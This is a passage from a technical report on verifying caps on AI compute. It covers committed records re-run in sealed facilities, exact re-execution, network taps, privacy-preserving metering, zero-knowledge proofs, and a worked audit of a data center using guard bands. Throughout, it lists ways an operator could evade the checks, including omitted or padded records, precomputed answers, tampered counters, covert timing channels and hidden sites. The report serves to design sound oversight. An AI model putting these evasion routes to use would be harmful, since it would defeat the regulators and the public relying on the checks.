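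The verifier could instead estimate executed operations from power readings and compare them with the declared model operations. Baker and colleagues expect the two to match in inference because the software doesn't normally recompute results. Their expectation doesn't account for padding, which can multiply the work of an H100's matrix units by 64 when the chip serves a single user. A third version checks whether each chip's power pattern fits its declared work. It fails if an operator can do the work in fewer hours while keeping the same power pattern, and nobody knows yet how feasible that is.

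### False declarations and missing ones

An operator can describe its declared work falsely or leave work out. Detecting each requires a different check, and an operator that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker.

Re-execution, which means running declared work again, tests whether the operator described that work accurately, but it can't find work the operator left out. An operator that kept perfect records of 60% of its requests and none of the rest would pass every time. Compute accounting can expose the missing 40%, but only if it ran on chips the verifier knows about and the declared work really happened.

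An operator could therefore fill the gap in its accounts with invented work. Under a cap on inference, the obvious choice would be to invent training, since training doesn't count towards the cap. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to inflate a declaration. The operator could claim the same job twice, submit a program full of calculations that it never ran, or declare answers that it could predict without running the model. A verifier can limit duplicate claims and ask for intermediate results that only a real run would produce. Useless calculations are harder to spot in a long program, and Baker and colleagues consider them the hardest of the three to prevent.

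### Commit, sample and re-run

A full check of the declared work could go as follows:

1. The operator records every job. For a request to a language model, the record contains the prompt, the answer, a fingerprint of the model, the software version and the random seed, which is the starting number for the model's random choices.
2. The operator adds a secret random number to each record and publishes a hash of the result. The hash commits the operator to the record, because any later change would produce a different hash. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing a short prompt and testing the guess against the hash.
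3. After the operator has published the hashes, the verifier picks some at random.
4. The operator brings the chosen records and the model to a sealed facility. The verifier supplies and runs the computers inside, while the operator's guards control the building and everything that leaves it.
5. The computers check the records against the hashes, run the work again and compare the results. They also count the operations with performance counters, which the verifier can trust here because it controls the machines.
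6. A single result leaves the building: pass or fail.

Step 2 must come before step 3. If the operator knew which records the verifier would choose, it could make only those records accurate.

The chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number of samples)

If 1% of records are false, a sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 samples work as well for a trillion requests as for a million. But if only 0.1% are false, the same sample has a 26% chance of finding one, and the verifier needs about 3,000 samples to get back to 95%.

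A small share of false records can hide a larger share of the computing. If every record declares the same amount of work, but 1% of them each omit a further ten times that amount, the true total is 10% higher than the declared one. An operator could also put all its false statements into a few enormous jobs that a random sample of records would probably miss. To prevent this, the verifier can pick random chips at random moments and ask which record covers the work running there. A job's chance of being picked then grows in proportion to its size, and a busy chip with no record is evidence that the operator left work out.

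The 95% figure also assumes that re-running a false record always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, 300 samples give a 78% chance of detection. Honest records can also fail to match by accident. If one in 1,000 does, about a quarter of audits of honest records will include a mismatch, so the verifier should repeat a failed check before opening an investigation.

The re-runs need little computing. For a model with 50 billion active parameters and requests of 6,000 tokens, 300 samples take about 1.8 × 10^17 operations, which one H100 can do in half an hour at 10% utilization. If the verifier has to re-run each request together with 63 others that the server processed at the same time, the total rises to about 32 chip-hours, which is still trivial for a large operator.

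Storing the records is a bigger problem for privacy. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own records and produce them on request. The operator could also delete every record the verifier didn't select, as long as the verifier draws its sample soon after the operator publishes the hashes.

The main technical weakness is that a program could be written to deceive the verifier. For example, it could contain answers computed in advance and copy them out when the verifier runs it. Baker and colleagues list many possible defences, such as checking the program's structure, but say it is unclear which would be enough.

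### Getting the same answer twice

Even an honest re-run can produce a different answer. Computers round the result after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Vosti* (2026) explains why the order varies on a live server. Requests join and leave the group that the chip is processing, and the software splits long prompts into pieces. Both affect the size of the matrices, and the chip's method of calculation depends on that size. A tiny difference can change one word of the output, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

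One solution is to accept small differences and look for large ones. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's answer with the output of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed, so an honest provider's answer should differ only slightly. The method needed 300 tokens of output to detect models secretly reduced to 4-bit numbers. Given one unaltered and one reduced model, it would identify the reduced one more than 99.9% of the time. It adds no overhead for the provider.

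Checking that recomputed answers closely match the declared ones may not be enough to enforce a cap on computing. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* warns that an operator could run undeclared requests in the same batch as declared ones. The declared answers would still pass the check, even though the chip had done extra work. An exact match is harder to fake because the rounding errors depend on how the chip did the calculation.

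The paper also finds that exact re-runs are practical. Two widely used inference programs gave repeatable results without settings that would slow them down, as long as the operator recorded the right details and the software avoided operations that finish in an unpredictable order. The re-run didn't need the same chip, because software could imitate the rounding of several NVIDIA chips. A regulator would still have to test this on the private software that large companies use and on chips from other makers.

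### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without disrupting it. A verifier can install taps where cables enter and leave a data center. The traffic there includes customers' prompts, the model's answers and instructions from staff. To keep these private, the tap can send the verifier just a hash of each piece of traffic and the time it passed, while the operator keeps the content.

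This closes a gap in the re-execution procedure, where an operator could leave a request out of its own log. If the request came from outside, the tap has already hashed it, and when the verifier picks that hash, the operator has to produce the matching content. If the traffic was encrypted, the operator can supply the old keys inside the sealed facility.

Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the edge of a data center would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data center. The estimate assumes that a group of 256 chips generates 385,000 tokens a second. Services often send each token separately, wrapped in about 250 bytes of formatting, so the group produces 0.77 gigabits a second, and a site with 200,000 chips would produce about 600. As a safety margin, Cankaya allows for 100 times as much traffic, which would require about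 150 processing chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. These would cost $885,000 in total, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data center. The total excludes installation, guards and inspections.

Stock exchanges already use similar equipment for a similar reason. Traders may try to hide what they did, and regulators need complete records with exact times. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse has installed dozens of such devices.

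Traffic in and out of a data center is a poor measure of computation on its own, because hidden reasoning and discarded drafts may never leave the building and a model can train for weeks on data already inside. Network taps are more useful when combined with re-execution. The taps show how many requests there were, and re-running requests shows how many operations a typical one takes.

According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), taps at the cluster's edge don't directly prevent secret work, but they make it hard to get the results out. An operator could still hide information in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their headers. Equipment that rewrites the headers and changes the timing can remove most of this. Cankaya roughly estimates that about 100 bits a second might still get through, but nobody has tested the figure on real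 traffic. At that rate, smuggling out a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 2,500 years, but an operator could still send out 32 megabytes a month, which is plenty for research findings.

Taps inside the cluster could observe the secret work itself, but they are much harder to build because chips exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world, and any delay slows the whole system. A verifier could record random samples instead of all the traffic. Cankaya estimates that tapping the links to storage would cost 0.3–0.5% as much as the data center, and tapping the optical links between chips would cost 0.2–1.5% as much.

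Many of the fastest links are copper, which is harder to tap than optical fibre. A simple splitter can divert some of the light from a fibre, but a copper tap has to read the electrical signal and send it on. Developing one requires help from the companies that make the networking chips, and manufacturing could not start for at least a year. NVIDIA already connects 72 chips by copper within one rack, and traffic that stays inside the rack never reaches an optical tap. Google's groups of linked chips can contain more than 9,000 chips each, so a whole training run could take place inside one group without its traffic crossing a tap placed between groups.

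### What electricity meters have already solved

Electricity companies faced a similar conflict when they introduced smart meters. A monthly reading is enough for a bill and reveals little. Readings every 15 minutes help the company run the grid, but they can reveal when people sleep or whether a child is home alone. Sultan (2018), in *A Comprehensive Review on Privacy-Preserving Metering in Smart Grid*, says the loss of privacy depends on how often the meter reports, whether the reading can be traced to a particular customer, and how precise the reading is.

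Rounded hourly totals for a whole AI data center, like those suggested earlier for counters and signed logs, limit all three. Inspectors can examine the detailed readings on site under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors already do with the logs of their monitoring devices.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes coarse audits. Twice a year, cloud companies would report the total computing each customer used, supported by billing and utilization records. The verifier would not see prompts or models. But the calculation multiplies the chips' rated speed by a utilization figure supplied by the cloud company, and a half-yearly total can't show whether a customer exceeded a cap for a few hours. Erben and colleagues add that such evidence is weaker when the cloud company and the AI developer are closely linked or are the same firm.

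Cryptography can hide the details without making the total less exact. Some of the metering schemes that Sultan reviews use Pedersen commitments. To commit to a reading x, the meter picks a random number r and publishes

C = g^x × h^r

where g and h are public values in a number system in which nobody can feasibly work back from C to x. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the readings, because the exponents add. Raising a commitment to the power k gives a commitment to k times the reading. An electricity company can therefore multiply each hidden reading by the price at that time, combine the results and check the final bill, while the household reveals only the total.

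The same arithmetic would work for tokens. An operator could commit to how many tokens each model processed in an hour. The verifier would raise each commitment to the power of that model's operations per token and multiply the results. The operator would then reveal the hour's total operations, but not how customers divided their use among the models. The verifier would still need to know each model's operations per token.

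The electricity precedent is limited because the schemes in Sultan's comparison all assume a tamper-proof meter, which AI chips don't yet have. The cryptography proves that the total follows from the readings, but not that the readings are true. Some of the schemes also use a rechargeable battery to hide a household's pattern of consumption from the electricity company, and a data center with large batteries could try to hide its own pattern from a verifier's power meter in the same way.

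### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a verifier check a calculation without needing a sealed facility. The operator produces a mathematical proof that a particular model, identified by its commitment, turned a given prompt into a given answer. The verifier can check the proof without learning the model's parameters, and the design can also keep the prompt and answer secret.

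According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), checking a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds, but producing one takes more computation. Some of the models tested are still small. *NanoZK* (2026) reports measured proofs only for model components up to 256 numbers wide, while the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, uses 768. The paper projects that producing a proof for that version would take about two minutes with 12 processors working in parallel.

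*Sable* (November 2026) is considerably further along. It took 92 seconds on a GPU to prove the computation for a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and a 16-token answer. The first proof on a new machine took 1,530 seconds, mostly because the software had to compile its programs, which it does only once. After that, one GPU could produce 300 proofs in under eight hours. Proving every request would take far too much computation, but proving a random sample looks practical, at least for similar models and short answers.

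*Sable* can currently show that a calculation is correct, but it can't guarantee that the proof reveals nothing else, because the part that would keep the data secret doesn't exist yet. Even a perfect proof would cover only the declared calculation. The operator could run other work on the same chip, so a verifier would still need compute accounting.

### Hidden data centers

None of these checks works on a data center the verifier doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* covers only traffic at known sites, and compute accounting begins with a list of known chips.

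Scher and colleagues would deal with this by tracking chips from the factory and banning groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would look for violations using sales records, surprise inspections and intelligence. Scher and colleagues add that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and that governments can share electricity data more easily than most intelligence.

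This reply is fairly strong for a cap as high as Aguirre's. To move 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s of work to a secret site where chips generate answers at 16% utilization, an operator would need about 126,000 H100s, in servers rated at roughly 160 MW. That would be hard to conceal within one country. The reply is weaker if the operator spreads the work over many small sites or rents chips from several cloud companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that cloud companies would probably have to share customer information to detect this.

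Employees are another source of evidence. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant staff regularly visit an office run by the verifier, where they could privately read declarations about their own work and say whether they are true. If all visits lasted the same amount of time, the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. These visits would need no new technology and would expose no customer data. But a company could limit knowledge of a violation to a few loyal people, and as AI takes over more engineering work, fewer people may know enough to report one.

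### Trust in the inspection equipment

The operator has good reason to fear equipment supplied by the verifier, because a tap or sealed facility that leaked data could expose the model. Scher and colleagues accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information. The verifier worries instead that the operator or a chip maker may have tampered with the equipment so that it always reports a pass.

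Proponents reply that the operator and the verifier don't need to trust the same device. Cankaya proposes that the operator place its own splitter on the cable that carries a tap's hashes to the verifier. The operator has the original traffic, so it can calculate the hashes itself and check that the tap sent nothing else. At the sealed facility, the operator can block radio signals and search people as they leave, while the verifier buys its computers from suppliers it trusts.

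A pass or fail also carries only one bit of information, so even a malicious test can extract very little. But a million tests could extract up to a million bits, so both sides should agree in advance on the number and content of the tests.

A verifier can most easily re-run a computation exactly by using the same model of chip as the operator, but the chip's maker could have built in a secret way to falsify results. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the program to run on another company's chips as a cross-check. The verifier could also simulate the original chip in full, but one expert told Baker's team that this would take about 10,000 times as much computing.

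These checks are still mostly designs. Baker and colleagues say that the things still to be built or identified include sealed clusters, suitable taps and tamper-proof enclosures. They expect operators to find ways around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

### Cost

The objection that the system would cost too much applies mainly to the sensors. Edge taps are cheap, and random sampling limits the computing needed for re-runs. Sensors could be expensive because the most accurate accounting might need one for every chip, and the world's data centers contain millions of chips. Baker and colleagues reply that one sensor per rack would be enough if the verifier accepts a larger margin of error.

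That trade is reasonable for enforcing a cap when the operator is far below it. A regulator could start every operator on the cheaper method and require the more accurate one only from those whose estimated use, with its margin of error, reaches the cap. Operators near the cap would then have to choose between paying for better measurement and using less computing.

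## A worked audit of one data center

In this example, an auditor examines one busy hour at a data center with 20,000 H100s and a cap of 5 × 10^18 executed operations per second, averaged over an hour. The site and its readings are invented, but the errors are based on published tests where these exist. One company runs the site and uses it only to serve customers, so all of the site's computation counts toward the cap. The company serves one model, which applies all of its 50 billion parameters to every token.

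### Four estimates for the same hour

The auditor starts with the chip count. In 16-bit arithmetic, 20,000 H100s at 989 trillion FLOP/s each have an installed peak of 1.98 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about four times the cap. In 8-bit arithmetic, the peak is eight times the cap. A site with fewer than about 2,500 H100s could not exceed the cap in either format, so the auditor would not need to check anything else.

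The performance counters show that the matrix units were busy in 22% of cycles, while the clock averaged 1,700 MHz against a maximum of 1,830. If all the work was 16-bit, the rate was

0.22 × (1,700 ÷ 1,830) × 1.98 × 10^19 = 4.04 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The company reports that it processed 35 million tokens a second. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 10^11 operations, so the reported rate implies 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

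The auditor's own power meters show that the chips drew 6.6 MW, or 330 W each. Nobody appears to have published the energy per operation for H100s serving customers, so the auditor assumes it is between 1.1 and 2.2 picojoules for this site's mix of work, the same factor-of-two spread that Kimpson and colleagues measured on A100s doing 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing 6.6 MW by each value gives 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

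| Method | Estimate (10^18 FLOP/s) | What it measures | Against the cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count, 16-bit | 19.8 | Capacity | Undecided |
| Counters, if 16-bit | 4.04 | Executed operations | Below |
| Counters, if 8-bit | 8.09 | Executed operations | Above |
| Power, if 16-bit | 3.0–6.0 | Executed operations | Undecided |
| Company's report | 3.5 | Model operations | Below |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they measure different things and two of them depend on an assumption the auditor has not yet checked.

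### Explaining the 13% gap

The company's figure is 13% below the 16-bit counter figure, a difference of 0.54 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Some difference is normal, because the counters include work that the company's formula leaves out. The auditor can estimate each part of that work from the company's serving records.

Suppose the average request has 6,000 tokens, 90% of them in the prompt, and the service generates answers for 48 users at a time. Suppose also the model has 60 layers and an attention width of 8,000.

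| Item | 10^18 FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Company's report | 3.50 |
| Attention, about 6% on top of the parameter operations | 0.20 |
| Padding while reading prompts, at 3% | 0.09 |
| Padding while writing answers, with 48 of 64 rows in use | 0.12 |
| Expected counter reading | 3.91 |
| Actual counter reading | 4.04 |
| Unexplained | 0.13 |

The unexplained part is about 3% of the counter reading. Drafts that the model rejected could account for it, and so could a small error in either figure.

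The auditor needs the margin of error on both figures to decide how large a remainder should trigger an inquiry. Suppose each figure is accurate to within 0.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s about 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is about 17% of this counter reading. A remainder larger than that should trigger an inquiry. Even the whole gap of 0.54 × 10^18 FLOP/s is smaller, so the auditor would ask for the serving records but would not yet suspect the company.

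Real mistakes can be larger. In the study by Pedersen and colleagues, the software's figure was 24% below the counters' figure because the formula left out recomputation. The same shortfall here would be almost 10^18 FLOP/s and would trigger an inquiry.

The auditor should also investigate a smaller remainder if it keeps appearing, because averaging over many hours shrinks random errors but doesn't remove the gap caused by omitted work. A sudden change in the remainder also needs an explanation. If the counters normally read 15% above the report and one day read 30% above it, the company should be able to point to a new model or a change in traffic.

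A gap can also be too small. If the service wrote answers for only eight users at a time, seven eighths of the rows would be padding, and the expected counter reading would rise to about 6.2 × 10^18. A reading of 4.04 × 10^18 would then suggest that someone had tampered with the counters or that the serving records were wrong.

### If the chips used 8-bit numbers

If all the work was 8-bit, the same counter reading means 8.09 × 10^18 FLOP/s and the site is far over the cap.

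The site would reach the cap if 24% of its busy cycles were 8-bit and the rest were 16-bit. Those 8-bit cycles would account for 38% of its operations, because an 8-bit cycle does twice as many operations as a 16-bit one. An auditor who accepts the company's word that it used only 16-bit numbers therefore lets the company decide the audit's result.

The power reading may be consistent with either 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. The figure of 8.09 × 10^18 lies well above the band of 3 to 6 × 10^18, but that band assumed 16-bit arithmetic. On the A100, the most efficient 8-bit operation used 0.786 picojoules, compared with 1.10 for the most efficient 16-bit one. If the H100 follows the same ratio, the top of the band rises to 8.4 × 10^18 for 8-bit arithmetic, which is high enough to include the 8.09 × 10^18 figure.

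The token report is more useful here because the number of model operations doesn't depend on the number format. With 8-bit numbers, the expected 3.91 × 10^18 FLOP/s would keep the matrix units busy for only about 11% of cycles, half of the 22% that the counters recorded. The auditor can't tell from this whether the chips used 8-bit numbers, but if they did, the company's records leave out about half of the work.

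The auditor can settle the question by reading NVIDIA's separate counter for 16-bit matrix work and running the detailed profiler for a few minutes on randomly chosen servers. If the 16-bit counter also shows about 22%, the auditor can keep the 16-bit figure.

The company may still have altered its driver. If every counter reading were 30% too low, the true rate would be 5.8 × 10^18, which is over the cap but still inside the 16-bit power band. The auditor could detect the alteration from the meters only if the driver hid more than about a third of the work. For anything less, the auditor has to rely on the token records and on re-running a sample of requests.

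### Setting the acceptance limit

Once the format is settled, the auditor can compare the reading of 4.04 × 10^18 with the cap of 5 × 10^18. Whether the site passes depends on how accurate the reading is. Laboratories face the same problem when they test water for excess mercury, and metrology, the science of measurement, has standard rules for it.

The main international guidance is JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It distinguishes the legal limit on the true value from the acceptance limit, which is the highest measured value that passes. The difference between the two limits is called the guard band.

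Without a guard band, any reading up to the cap passes. This is simple, but a site with a reading at the cap of 5 × 10^18 has about a 50% chance of being over it. A common choice is to set the guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty, which is twice the standard uncertainty. If errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within the expanded uncertainty of the reading about 95% of the time, and the chance that a passing site is over the cap is at most 2.3%.

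We assume a counter error of 10% for this audit. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues, H100 readings corrected for padding were within two percentage points of the true utilization in at least 99% of matrix multiplications. This site's utilization is about 20%, so an error of two points would be 10% of the reading. The 10% is a working assumption because nobody has tested the counters on a live inference service.

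The "10%" could be either the expanded uncertainty or the standard uncertainty, expressed as a share of the cap. If it is the expanded uncertainty, the acceptance limit is 4.5 × 10^18 and the site passes easily, with about a 1 in 16,000 chance that it is really over the cap. If it is the standard uncertainty, the guard band doubles, the limit falls to 4.0 × 10^18 and the site narrowly fails, with about a 2.7% chance that it is really over the cap.

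It also matters what the 10% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of the reading rather than the cap, the two acceptance limits become 4.55 and 4.17 × 10^18, and the site passes under both. If the rule were only "within 10%", the parties would be left to argue about this after seeing the result.

*Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international laboratory accreditation association ILAC, lists several guard bands and the risk associated with each. The table applies them to this cap, with the 10% taken as a share of the cap.

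| Guard band, as a multiple of expanded uncertainty | Maximum chance that a passing site is over the cap | Acceptance limit if 10% is expanded uncertainty (10^18) | Acceptance limit if 10% is standard uncertainty (10^18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.83 | 5% | 4.59 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.16% | 4.25 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The same reading can pass under one rule and fail under another, so ILAC expects the parties to agree on the rule before anyone measures.

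A guard band protects the public, but an acceptance limit of 4.5 × 10^18 also keeps an honest operator from using the last tenth of its allowance. The operator can recover half of that tenth by paying for better measurement, since halving the uncertainty would raise the acceptance limit to 4.75 × 10^18.

A fine should require a reading that exceeds the cap by enough to allow for measurement error. OIML gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. If the speed limit is 100 km/h, officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should ticket only drivers measured at about 107 km/h or more. For this data center, where the standard uncertainty is 0.25 × 10^18, the same confidence requires a reading of at least about 5.8 × 10^18.

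ILAC describes a scheme with four outcomes, two of them for readings between the limits. This site would pass with a reading up to 4.5 × 10^18, conditionally pass up to 5.0 × 10^18, conditionally fail up to 5.5 × 10^18 and fail above that. A regulator could let a site with a conditional result keep running while the auditor installs better meters or examines more of its records.

None of these rules can handle an unknown number format. OIML's method assumes that the auditor has already corrected every known systematic error. The unknown format leaves two possible values, 4.04 × 10^18 and 8.09 × 10^18, rather than a spread around a best estimate, so a wider guard band would only hide the problem.

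Missing data can also use up the margin. If the auditor counts every missing interval as full-speed 16-bit work, gaps in 3% of the readings would raise the total from 4.04 × 10^18 to 4.5 × 10^18. Some gaps are likely, because the site produces 2.4 million readings an hour at one reading per chip every 30 seconds.

### An hour or a month

Suppose on every day of the following month, the site averages 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s for two busy hours and 3.2 × 10^18 for the other 22. Its monthly average is 3.5 × 10^18, well below the acceptance limit, but the site exceeds the hourly cap 60 times. If every hour were below the cap, the monthly average would have to be too.

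Even an hourly average needs a precise definition. If the site runs at 7.5 × 10^18 from 2:30 to 3:30 and at 2 × 10^18 before and after, the clock hours starting at 2:00 and 3:00 both average 4.75 × 10^18. The rule should therefore apply to any 60 consecutive minutes.

A regulator that prefers monthly reports could compensate with a lower limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows some states to do this for power plants that emit sulfur dioxide. EPA's *Guidance for 1-Hour SO2 Nonattainment Area SIP Submissions* (2014) explains that a 30-day limit is usually looser than an hourly limit set at the same number, so the 30-day limit has to be lower to be equally strict.

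The agency's method compares the highest hourly emissions with the highest 30-day averages. In its example, the 99th percentile was 493 pounds an hour for hourly emissions and 338 for 30-day averages, a ratio of 0.685. Multiplying an hourly limit of 1,831 pounds by that ratio gave a 30-day limit of 1,254 pounds an hour. Across 615 coal-burning sources, the average ratio ranged from 0.63 to 0.79, depending on their pollution controls.

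For the invented site, the 99th percentile of the hourly values is 6.5 × 10^18 and the monthly average is about 3.5 × 10^18, a ratio of 0.53. The average exceeds the equivalent monthly limit of about 2.7 × 10^18, so the site fails, which is the correct result.

The method may not work well for AI. EPA expects states to need at least three to five years of hourly data from stable operation, while an AI service can change its models and traffic within months. Short spikes also matter more if a cap exists to stop AI from working too fast, because the spike itself is then the harm. A spike in emissions does little damage unless it coincides with weather that keeps the pollution near the ground, which is why EPA partly agreed with industry groups that short spikes rarely cause a violation. A monthly limit could still be useful for screening AI, but the hourly limit should remain in force.

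### The order of work

An auditor could carry out the whole check in six steps:

1. **Fix the quantity and the period.** The rule should specify executed operations, any 60 consecutive minutes, the treatment of missing data, the meaning of "10%" and the guard band. The parties settle all of this before the auditor takes a reading.
2. **Confirm the inventory.** The site should have 2,500 servers with eight H100s each. The auditor compares the list with sales records and has the chips in a random sample of 59 servers prove their identity.
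3. **Collect two independent readings.** Counters and token reports both pass through the company's software, so they don't count as independent of each other. The auditor pairs the counters with its own power meters and uses the token report as a third source.
4. **Reconcile them.** The auditor settles the number format first, then adds attention, padding and rejected drafts to the company's figure. A remainder above 0.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s leads to an inquiry, and so does a smaller one that persists.
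5. **Sample the records.** The auditor looks for randomly chosen customer bills in the token log and re-runs some of the requests.
6. **Decide.** The auditor compares the busiest 60 minutes with the acceptance limit. If the work was 16-bit and the 10% is the expanded uncertainty, the hour at 4.04 × 10^18 passes, but the later busy hours at 6.5 × 10^18 fail. If the auditor can't confirm the format, it should use the 8-bit figure, and the first hour fails too.
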